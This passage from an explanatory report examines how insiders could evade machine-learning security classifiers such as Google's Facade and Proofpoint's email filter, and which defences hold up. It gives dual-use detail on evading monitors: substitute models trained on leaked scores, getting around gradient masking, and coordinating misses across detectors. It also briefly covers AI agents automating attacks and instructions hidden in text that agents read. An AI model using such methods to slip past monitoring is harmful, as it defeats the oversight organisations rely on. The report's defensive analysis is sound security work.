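
Ordinary employees at Google can learn which features Facade uses, whereas the earlier comparison of roles assumed they could only guess a detector's features. Google shares the method openly inside the company, and the researchers have released a Python version of the model with the code that constructs the features. The access logs used for training, the weights and the feature values stay private.

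Privacy is part of the reason for this openness. Google built the context features from information that employees can already see about one another, and it tells staff how the system works. This seems fairer than secret monitoring, but it gives every employee grey-box knowledge, including most of the feature set, which was the most useful knowledge for attackers in the PDFrate experiments.

An employee still can't compute a gradient without the private weights, and the open code only partly helps them build a substitute. Facade's inputs are lists of usernames, so a model trained on another organisation's logs would have learned about different people. To build a closely matching substitute, an employee would need records of who opened what across much of Google. They also wouldn't know the threshold, which changes with other people's behaviour, or get direct feedback, since the scores go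 to the security team.

An engineer who maintains Facade may have access to all of this. The published tests suggest that this knowledge could stay useful longer than it would for many detectors. When Kantchelian and colleagues used a year-old model, it found the highest-ranked attack events about as well as a new one. Google therefore doesn't have to retrain often, but if a model stays in use for a year, a former engineer's copy of the weights stays exact for that year. Their copy of the feature values would go out of date sooner, because Google refreshes the context features daily and a resource's features change each time somebody opens it.

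### Poisoning was measured and evasion was not

Facade learns from employees' past behaviour, so a monitored employee contributes to its training data as well as its inputs. To test the effect of training data that already contained the attack, Kantchelian and colleagues copied the volunteers' attack events into the data, marked them as normal, and retrained the model.

| Copies of each attack event | Result |
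|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Facade still found attack events with 0.001% of events audited |
| 16 | It found them only with about 0.01% audited |
| 256 or more | It did worse than random selection |

With 256 copies, the 980 events become about 250,000, or 0.0025% of the 10 billion events in the training set. The model's resistance therefore depends less on the overall share of bad data than on how often the same unusual access appears in training. But the test was deliberately severe, since the copies were exact and came from all 15 attackers at once, and it did not measure evasion.

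Kantchelian and colleagues concede that an employee can influence some of the features that affect their Facade score. They present no measurements of evasion, but argue that colleagues would notice many such changes and might ask questions, and that trying to evade Facade could make the employee more visible to Google's other detectors.

This is plausible, because changing one's behaviour at work has social consequences that changing pixels or packets doesn't. But Sheatsley and colleagues had an equally plausible reason to expect that constraints would protect network detectors, and their own attack proved them wrong. The *Facade* paper doesn't show how large a perturbation an employee would need or how many colleagues would notice it. A second exercise, in which supervised volunteers who had studied the method tried to avoid detection, would be more informative than further argument.

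Facade's threat model also leaves out employees who can alter the logs or the model. *NLLog* (2026), a more recent log-based detector, explicitly assumes that the attacker doesn't disable logging, alter the fixed text of log messages or modify the model's weights, although it discusses mitigations in case this assumption fails. It claims to address "semantic evasion", but defines this as log events whose content departs from normal behaviour. An adversarial example would instead be designed to resemble normal behaviour.

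### The simulated company behind most of the research

Few researchers have access to logs like Google's, so most use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which simulates activity at a fictional company. The CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute generated the data from scenarios such as an employee using a thumb drive to steal files before leaving the company. CERT also keeps a database of more than 1,000 real insider cases, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020).

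Release 4.2, among the most widely used, covers 1,000 employees from January 2010 to May 2011. *MambaITD* (2025) counts 32,770,222 events in it, 7,323 of them malicious. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes this release as "dense" because it contains so many attackers. The 70 attackers make up 7% of the staff, whereas the volunteers in Google's exercise made up less than 0.015% of its workforce.

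CERT's biggest weakness is its harmless activity. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that CERT's creators sampled it at random under simple probabilistic assumptions, while real employees are much more varied and unpredictable. A detector may therefore raise fewer false alarms on CERT than it would in a real company. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the way CERT was generated doesn't guarantee that its different logs agree with one another, and that researchers can't generate new versions with other settings. It also notes that CERT leaves out tactics such as social engineering and predates workplace tools such as Slack.

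These weaknesses limit what CERT can show about adversarial examples. If real behaviour is messier than the simulation, a company has to raise the detector's threshold to keep false alarms manageable, and a real attack would then start closer to the decision boundary than a simulated one. Robustness measured on CERT could therefore be too optimistic. Researchers can also run altered malware to see whether it still works, but CERT's employees are simulated, so nobody can test whether a person could have behaved as an altered record describes and still stolen the files.

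Researchers sometimes treat CERT's imaginary company as real. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) calls CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and uses it to check whether results from another simulation generalise. The framework's best-performing full configuration reduced false alarms from 79.72 to 6.32 a day. At the same rate per employee, a company with 100,000 staff would have at least 600 false alarms a day, compared with the budget of 10 audits that Google's researchers set themselves.

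### A gradient attack on CERT in 2022

In *Hybrid Deep Learning Model using SPCAGAN Augmentation for Insider Threat Analysis*, Gayathri, Sajjanhar and Xiang (2022) ran gradient attacks on classifiers trained with CERT data. They mainly wanted to make detectors more accurate by generating extra examples of malicious behaviour. They summarised each employee's day as 47 features, including login and email counts, message sentiment, and personality test scores.

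They then altered malicious examples with FGSM and DeepFool and tested four types of classifier. They calculated the perturbations on a simple neural network that they knew completely. The table gives the F-scores on release 4.2. The F-score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | Unaltered data | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
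| Simple neural network | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional network | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Both combined | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hybrid with Bayesian layers | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

There are several reasons to doubt the reported numbers. If they are accurate, an insider-threat classifier is as vulnerable to gradient attacks as an image classifier, and the hybrid model resists these attacks best.

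Gayathri and colleagues write that they gave the altered samples random labels before adding them to the test data. If they scored the classifiers against those labels, even a perfect classifier would have been marked wrong on some samples. On release 5.2, FGSM made many more of the simple network's alarms wrong, but it also raised the network's recall, the share of malicious examples it found, from 0.75 to 0.90. An employee trying to hide would have wanted recall to fall.

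Some of the results also appear to be copying errors. Under FGSM on release 4.2, the combined model has the same five scores, to four decimal places, as another model that was trained on different synthetic data and wasn't under attack. The paper lists only 1,048,575 web records for this release, which is the most rows an Excel sheet can hold below a header. Its logs contain about 5.4 million events in total, while *MambaITD* counts 32.8 million, so a spreadsheet may have cut off most of the browsing history.

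Even if the numbers were reliable, the attack would be far from anything an employee could do. FGSM changes features that include the results of a personality test. The description of the attack sets no limit on the size of the perturbation and doesn't require the features to remain consistent. The study is best read as an early attempt to apply image attacks to records of human behaviour.

The newer studies above don't fill this gap. *MambaITD* and *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* report how well their detectors find the attacks already in CERT. *OrgForge-IT* offers more flexible synthetic data, which could support better attack experiments, but its employees are still simulated.

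### Proofpoint's exposed scores

In the clearest recorded example of an attack on a classifier in use, researchers at the security company Silent Break Security targeted the email filter sold by Proofpoint. They presented their work at the DerbyCon conference in 2019.

Proofpoint's system wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed, the technical lines that most people never read. The researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the classifier on them, and used the copy to learn which content got better scores. They could then write malicious emails that the real filter would score favourably. This is the substitute attack described earlier, with scores in place of labels. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter gave each word a numerical score. If so, the researchers could use the copy to find which words to add or avoid.

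Sources disagree about how much protection the attack removed. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a summary of the case, says that the emails went undetected by the live system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that the researchers had studied one spam-detection engine, which customers commonly use with another scoring service. (CVE-2019-20634 is the attack's number in the public list of software vulnerabilities.) Both could be right, since the emails might have got past the full system in the researchers' tests but not every customer's system. Proofpoint has an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but its point about other detectors applies to any attack prepared on a copy of a single model.

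The official severity rating is 3.7 out of 10, or "low". According to the breakdown reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2019-20634*, the rating includes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leak of the scores but not the malicious emails that an attacker could write with their help. The breakdown also lists no required privileges, so the attacker doesn't have to be an insider, although an employee of a Proofpoint customer would have been well placed to collect scores from their own inbox.

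MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the Proofpoint case and labels it an exercise, meaning that researchers, not criminals, carried it out. Version 5.0.0 of the catalogue had 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). That version also began to grade each technique by the evidence for it. The grade "feasible" means only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and the 2022 attack on CERT would get that grade at most.

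These grades are useful because published counts of attacks often mix laboratory work with crime, so readers who see only the number of case studies could easily overestimate how often anyone outside research has evaded a classifier.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compare academic research with practice. Several of them work for companies, including Meta and the Norton Research Group. They conclude that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, although researchers have published many powerful algorithms for the purpose. Their evidence includes 100 phishing pages that evaded a detector and entries to a 2021 contest to beat anti-phishing systems.

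*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a later paper on network intrusion, repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It describes blind perturbations as more practical because they require no knowledge of the model. It also argues that most defences against gradient attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits in this field.

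That last step may go too far when the attacker is an insider. The paper dismisses gradient attacks because a real attacker can't see a deployed model's gradients and outsiders can't query the detector, but those obstacles don't stop every data scientist or analyst.

It would also be hard to find evidence that an attacker had used gradients. A successful adversarial example raises no alarm, so investigators may never look at it. If they find it, they see an odd file or an unusual pattern of activity, which doesn't show whether the attacker calculated it or found it by trial and error. They would probably need the attacker's computer or a confession to know.

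An attacker also does not need gradients to produce an adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attacker who follows the same search as the paper's gradient attack but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. The gradient only makes the search more efficient by identifying the important bytes.

In 2022, Aloraini and colleagues cited a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial perturbation by the end of that year. The evidence that Apruzzese and colleagues gathered in the same year gives little support to that figure.

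An insider has even more reason to choose a simple tactic. An employee with legitimate access to a file may be able to take it without triggering a detector like Facade, as its designers admit. Calculating a perturbation makes sense mainly for someone who needs to do something that would look abnormal and who knows the detector unusually well. That combination is probably rare, but it would also be the hardest for an organisation to notice.

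### Stealing a model and using it to evade

Reports of insider attacks on AI can easily confuse stealing a model with attacking it. An employee who copies a model's weights has stolen information, even if they never use it against the model. They may want to sell the weights or take them to a competitor. In the Facade exercise, the volunteers who targeted AI research were looking for model weights, among other things, as valuable secrets rather than as a way to fool a classifier. MITRE ATLAS (2026) likewise lists gaining access to a model as a separate tactic, which an attacker can use to gather information, prepare an attack or submit inputs.

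A confirmed case of insider evasion would need evidence that an insider used what they knew about a classifier to alter an input, and that the classifier then misclassified it. The Proofpoint researchers used information about the model to evade it, but they did so as an exercise and needed no inside access. Google's volunteers were insiders, but they weren't trying to change their scores. Gayathri and colleagues had full knowledge of their classifier, but they attacked simulated records on their own computers.

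None of these sources describes a confirmed case of an insider using knowledge of a deployed classifier to craft an adversarial example against it. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies rarely publish details of insider incidents. Kantchelian and colleagues give the sensitivity of the subject as one reason for the lack of research. Within weeks of its introduction, Facade uncovered several serious malicious events that nobody at Google had suspected. Those events might never have been recorded without the new detector, and an insider who evades a detector leaves even less to record.

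## Defences when the attacker knows the system

An insider may already know whatever an organisation hides about its classifier, so the value of a defence depends partly on how much it relies on secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system must not require secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later reduced this to "The enemy knows the system being used", as Hall, Mundahl and Park recount in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers, so that anyone who proposes a defence should assume the attacker knows everything about how it works. A defence that survives this attacker also survives one who knows less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

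The opposing view is that hiding weights, features and thresholds still hinders the attacker. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the workings of an already well-designed system may make it harder to attack, because the attacker must first find out how it works. But they object to making secrecy the main protection, which is risky and can create a false sense of security. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle, arguing that it gives attackers unhindered access and so makes security look like a game biased in their favour. The paper also concedes that people who rely on obscurity in practice do so without any discernible method.

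The two sides partly disagree about whether slowing an attacker down counts as a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that if finding adversarial examples takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, and the defences are otherwise equal, the second is no more robust. That is right for an attacker who has a copy of the model and can leave a computer running overnight. It is less convincing for an employee who has to test each attempt through their own behaviour at work, because ten times as many attempts could mean ten times as many chances of being caught.

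*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) distinguishes a model's true robustness from its *obscurity* to a given attacker, which is the gap between the adversarial examples that exist and those the attacker can find. Suppose that 90% of inputs have an adversarial example within the permitted limit, but an outsider finds one for only 30%. The model appears to have a robust accuracy of 70%, but the true figure is 10% and the other 60 points are obscurity. A data scientist with the weights might find nearly all of the 90%, but even full inside knowledge can't push robust accuracy below 10%.

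A system designed on Kerckhoffs's principle holds up well against an insider who knows the design, because the defender has already assumed that the attacker knows it. The key must still stay secret, and an insider who holds it defeats the system. A defence that relies on hidden weights fails against employees who have seen them, and the organisation may not know who those employees are.

### Why weights make a poor key

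A model's weights lack three properties of a cryptographic key, which is random, quick to replace, and useless to someone who guesses it nearly right. The weights come from training data, so anyone with similar data can produce similar weights. Replacing them means retraining the model. An attacker also needs only an approximate guess. In the 100-feature example, an attacker with ε = 0.3 succeeds despite having 16 of the 100 signs wrong. The threshold is easier to replace, but an attacker can allow for a range of thresholds by making the perturbation slightly larger.

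In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed a defence that uses a secret key to control a transformation of the data. The attacker may know the algorithm but not the key. They report that the defence works against the best-known attacks in black-box and grey-box tests, but they did not address the white-box case, in which the attacker also has the key.

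*The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that checks whether an input produces forbidden activity inside the network. A secret key determines which activity is forbidden. If attackers work out the rule, the defender changes the key. A vendor could also sell mass-market and industrial versions with different keys, so that attacks developed on the mass-market version would fail against the industrial one.

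With these keyed defences, an organisation at least knows what to protect. Its data scientists could study the whole system while another team holds the key. However, the evidence for these defences is that particular attacks failed, whereas ciphers have been analysed for decades.

*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes also testing defences against a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the training process but not the resulting weights, much like a former data scientist whose employer has retrained the model. The paper still treats defence against a white-box attacker as the ultimate goal.

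### Adversarial training

In *adversarial training*, developers attack the model while they train it, so that it learns to classify the altered inputs correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the problem as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

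Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the average covers the training inputs x with their correct labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst loss low. Developers can't solve either exactly for a neural network, so they alternate between them:

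1. Take a small batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. Attack each input with PGD, using the model's current weights. Ten steps are common.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

The attack starts afresh whenever the weights change, so the model can't succeed by memorising one set of adversarial examples.

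PGD is unnecessary for a linear model, because the worst perturbation lowers a malicious file's score by exactly ε‖w‖₁. Suppose the 100-feature detector has no bias term and gives a malicious file a score of 2.0, half from 10 strong features and half from 90 weak ones. Each strong feature has a value of 1 in the direction of its weight and contributes 0.1. Adversarial training could move the detector towards weights of size 0.2 on the strong features and zero on the rest. The file's score would still be 2.0, but the L1 norm of the weights would fall from 10 to 2.

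| Detector | Score | Score after ε = 0.3 | Worst-case loss | ε needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 100 features | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.31 | 0.2 |
| Uses the 10 strong features | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 1.0 |

The loss is the usual one for logistic regression, log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the score. An attacker who knows every weight of the retrained detector still needs five times the perturbation. But the detector now ignores 90 features that held half of the evidence against this file, so it would make more mistakes on files whose strong features are missing or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues found the same trade-off when they removed non-robust features from photographs.

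### The cost in accuracy and computation

Attacking every training image with ten steps makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole process. They reduced the computation by training mainly on small images with a one-step attack, then finishing briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In one test, shrinking the images for the first stage cut computation by 75%, while accuracy fell by 2.5 points on unaltered images and by 2.0 points under attack.

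The loss of accuracy is hard to see in most papers, because researchers rarely report what an ordinary model would have achieved. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image models with ordinary ones. Models built to resist L∞ attacks were less accurate than ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 labels) and 8.5 on ImageNet. Exact matches were available for only about half of the robust models, including 10 of the 38 on CIFAR-100.

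A loss of this size could make a monitoring system unusable. If a detector scores 100,000 harmless working days and mislabels an additional 8% of them, the security team gets 8,000 extra alerts.

### How robust the best image classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They include two versions of PGD, which searches for small perturbations, and the query-based Square attack. In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard was a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained with 300 million synthetic images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a slightly better result, but its model was not on the leaderboard.

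| Dataset | L∞ limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, own measurement | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Top entry on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, own measurement on 5,000 images | not listed | 71.0% |

Defences against white-box attacks have improved. On the same CIFAR-10 test, an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of zero, the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 has 44.04%, and the leading model has about 74%. The leading model still mislabels the other 26% of images under white-box attack, including the 6% that it mislabels without one.

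More computation alone probably won't close this gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then in use. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the perturbation had changed about a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Those images aren't adversarial examples in the sense used so far, so a perfect score on this benchmark may not be a sensible goal.

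These percentages are difficult to apply to an insider. Adversarial training protects against the kind and size of perturbation in the inner maximum, but an employee's changes don't have to stay within a limit such as 8/255. The attack on botnet traffic, for example, added whole connections. In Šrndić and Laskov's test on PDFrate, training on altered files failed against a different kind of alteration. Developers of a monitoring system would need to put realistic changes of behaviour into the inner maximum, so they would first have to guess how an insider would behave.

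### Certificates from random noise

A robust accuracy measured by attacks can fall whenever someone invents a better attack. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size will change the label. *Randomised smoothing* can provide such a proof for almost any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every feature of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
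2. Classify every copy and output the most common label.
3. Use the votes to calculate a probability p that a noisy copy gets this label, erring on the low side.
4. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the output.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

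The formula comes from the worst case, a flat decision boundary, which makes a classifier the easiest to flip among all those that give the label to a share p of noisy copies. If the boundary is a distance d from the input, a copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p). A perturbation shorter than d leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side, whatever the shape of the boundary.

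The 100-feature detector has a flat boundary at an L2 distance of 2.0 from the malicious file, so with σ = 0.5, p = Φ(4), or about 0.99997. If a defender only counts votes and 1,000 copies are all labelled malicious, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 such copies, the radius rises to 1.91. More noise permits larger certificates, but it also hides more of the input, so accuracy usually falls.

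The organisation could give the weights, σ and the whole method to every employee without weakening the proof. But the certificate leaves out most of what an insider might do:

- *Larger perturbations and other norms.* A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.64 covers a change of just under 3/255 in every value, less than half the usual L∞ limit. For a raw count of logins, a single extra login is already a change of 1.
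- *Wrong labels.* The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. A theft that looks like normal work can get a certified label of "normal".
- *Changes outside the model.* An engineer who can write to the feature pipeline can move the input as far as they like. The proof also does not cover poisoned training data or an exception added for one account.
- *Predictable noise.* The proof assumes noise that the attacker can't foresee. An administrator who knows the random numbers in advance could search for an input that wins the vote on those particular copies, so the noise itself needs to be secret or freshly generated.

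### Classifiers that added content cannot fool

Many attacks on security classifiers add harmless content, because removing the harmful part would defeat the attacker's purpose. Carlini (2018), in *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, built a malware classifier that is provably robust against an attacker who can only insert new functionality. The classifier is *monotonic*, so adding content to a program can never make it look less malicious.

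The three-keyword PDF detector had weights of 0.5, 1 and −0.4, and the attacker changed a file's label by adding six copies of the third keyword. If the developers forbid negative weights and set the third weight to zero, adding keywords can't lower the file's score below 2, even if the attacker knows all the weights.

Carlini applied the idea to a neural network that examines which files a program opens. Before he added the monotonic restriction, inserting three harmless file accesses per program cut the share of malware the classifier found to below 10%. The monotonic version can't lose any detections this way, but it found only 33% of malware to begin with, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless programs. A monotonic classifier can't use signs that a program is legitimate to offset signs that it is malicious, which is probably one reason it misses so much malware.

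The proof also assumes that the attacker can't remove or replace anything. That may be true of an employee whose actions the company has already logged, but not of one who can still choose to take ten files instead of a hundred, or photograph a screen instead of copying a document. Facade's designers similarly tried to stop ordinary work from lowering an employee's total.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

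Many published defences appeared to work because the attacks used to test them couldn't find a useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues attacked seven such defences and found adversarial examples by adapting their attacks to each one.

Suppose the developers of the 100-feature detector round every feature to the nearest 0.5 before the model reads it. A tiny change to a feature then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and then apply the resulting perturbation to the complete system. If the file's features are already multiples of 0.5, rounding turns a change of 0.3 in each into a change of 0.5. The score falls by 5 instead of 3, so the rounding has helped the attacker.

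*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, notes that an attacker can also easily get around defences that hide the gradient by using a substitute model. The attacker trains a substitute whose gradient isn't hidden, crafts adversarial examples against it, and relies on them to transfer to the target.

Researchers have tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but not always well. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them this way (*AutoDojo*, 2026). By 2025, other researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, *AutoAdvExBench*, 2025).

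Standard tests have made such mistakes easier to catch. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found nearly all of them less robust than claimed, some by more than 10 points. But AutoAttack can be too weak for a particular defence. MeanSparse, a component that developers add to a trained network, appeared to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench now lists 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, slightly less than the model scored without it. Bunzel still gives 75.28%. The robust accuracy of another defence on the leaderboard fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when attackers tried more times from different starting points.

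An insider who has read the design documents is well placed to carry out an adaptive attack. Testing a defence only against fixed attacks therefore does not show whether it would withstand such an insider.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Adapting an attack to a new defence used to require an expert. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this, using 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. The agent received a description of each defence and its code, and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples. An insider on the project would also have the description and code.

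The researchers took 51 of the implementations from real research code and 24 from a course that presents simplified defences. An agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real code broke 21%. Giving the agent a published paper that explained how to break the defence didn't significantly help. These scores date from March 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

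*Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that improves attack algorithms instead of attacking one defence at a time. The agent repeatedly rewrites and tests the code of white-box attacks on language models. The resulting algorithms outperformed earlier ones on standard tests and worked on more than one model. The paper recommends that developers treat this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a new defence.

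Evidence from language models suggests that automated attacks can't yet fully replace human attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that simple algorithms such as PGD break image classifier defences far more effectively than a person could by hand, but that expert humans still routinely succeeded against language models where existing automated attacks had failed. *AutoDojo* tested ten defences against instructions hidden in the text that an AI agent reads, and found that tests with a fixed set of attacks often overestimate how well a defence works. These systems aren't classifiers with a fixed set of labels, so the success rates don't carry over, but researchers made the same mistake when testing defences for image classifiers.

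If automation continues to improve, insiders' lack of expertise will protect a classifier less. An analyst with a copy of the model and its documentation but no training in machine learning might then be able to carry out attacks that only the data scientist can carry out today.

### Limiting what each employee knows

An organisation can also restrict what any one person learns about a classifier. Most of the following measures are ordinary security practice, and the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments designed for other purposes.

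| Measure | What it takes from the attacker | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate access to features and weights | The combination needed to compute a gradient | Recommended; indirect measurements only |
| Logged access to model copies | Anonymity, but no knowledge | Recommended only |
| Retraining after staff leave | The current weights | Partly measured on malware and network detectors |
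| Withheld scores | The effect of each small change | Measured for query attacks, mostly on images |
| Independent detectors | Confidence that one evasion is enough | Measured on images, with mixed results |

Giving one person access to the features and another access to the weights protects much better against the person with the weights. The weights are of little use without the features, but someone who knows the features and has similar data can train a substitute model. The organisation would therefore gain more by limiting how many people have both the feature list and the training data. This is hard in a small team, because a data scientist normally needs both to find out why a model makes mistakes.

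Logging who opens or copies a model may discourage an employee who expects an investigation, but it doesn't make the model harder to attack. When somebody resigns, the organisation can use the log to judge whether to worry about what they know, although it can't record what they remember. A log is more useful if the people who appear in it can't edit it.

Retraining after an employee resigns makes their copy of the weights out of date, although some attacks based on it may still work. Replacing some of the features at the same time should help. Suppose a former data scientist plans to use ε = 0.3 against the 100-feature detector, which gives the unaltered file a score of 2.0. If retraining reverses the signs of 10 weights, the attack lowers the score by 2.4 and still succeeds. Replacing 20 of the features instead has the same result. If the organisation does both, and retraining reverses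 the signs of 8 of the 80 remaining weights, the score falls by only 1.92 and the detector catches the file. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the new features leave the unaltered file's score unchanged.

Withholding scores has the clearest measured effect, because attackers who see only labels need many more queries. It would also have prevented the Proofpoint researchers from collecting scores from email headers. Analysts often need some indication of how serious an alert is, but a label such as "high" or "medium" reveals much less than a number with four decimal places. Withholding scores works best against ordinary employees and outsiders. Neither it nor monitoring for repeated queries stops someone who has a copy of the model.

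A second, independent detector gives less protection against an attacker who knows both detectors, because that attacker can make their misses coincide. If each detector missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But suppose the second detector, like the first, has 100 features with weights of ±0.1, and the two share no features. An attacker who changes all 200 features by just over 0.2 evades both. The second detector doubles the number of features to change but doesn't increase the size of each change, although the extra changes may be difficult to produce in real behaviour.

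Experiments with detectors of adversarial images support this caution. *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) reviews earlier work in which attackers got past such detectors by adapting to them, and combining several weak detectors didn't produce a strong one. The paper's own detector measures how strongly each training example influences the model's response to a new input. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, was 95% to 100% when the attacker didn't know about the detector. In white-box attacks, where the attacker knew everything, it was 87% to 96% on MNIST digits, or else the attacker had to make much larger changes to the images. The researchers ran these white-box attacks themselves, and many defences have looked strong until somebody else attacked them.

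A second detector is most useful when the people who know the first know nothing about the second. Another team or an outside vendor could run it on different records, such as door access instead of file downloads. A data scientist who has perfected a perturbation against their own model would then have to submit it without knowing what the second detector measures.
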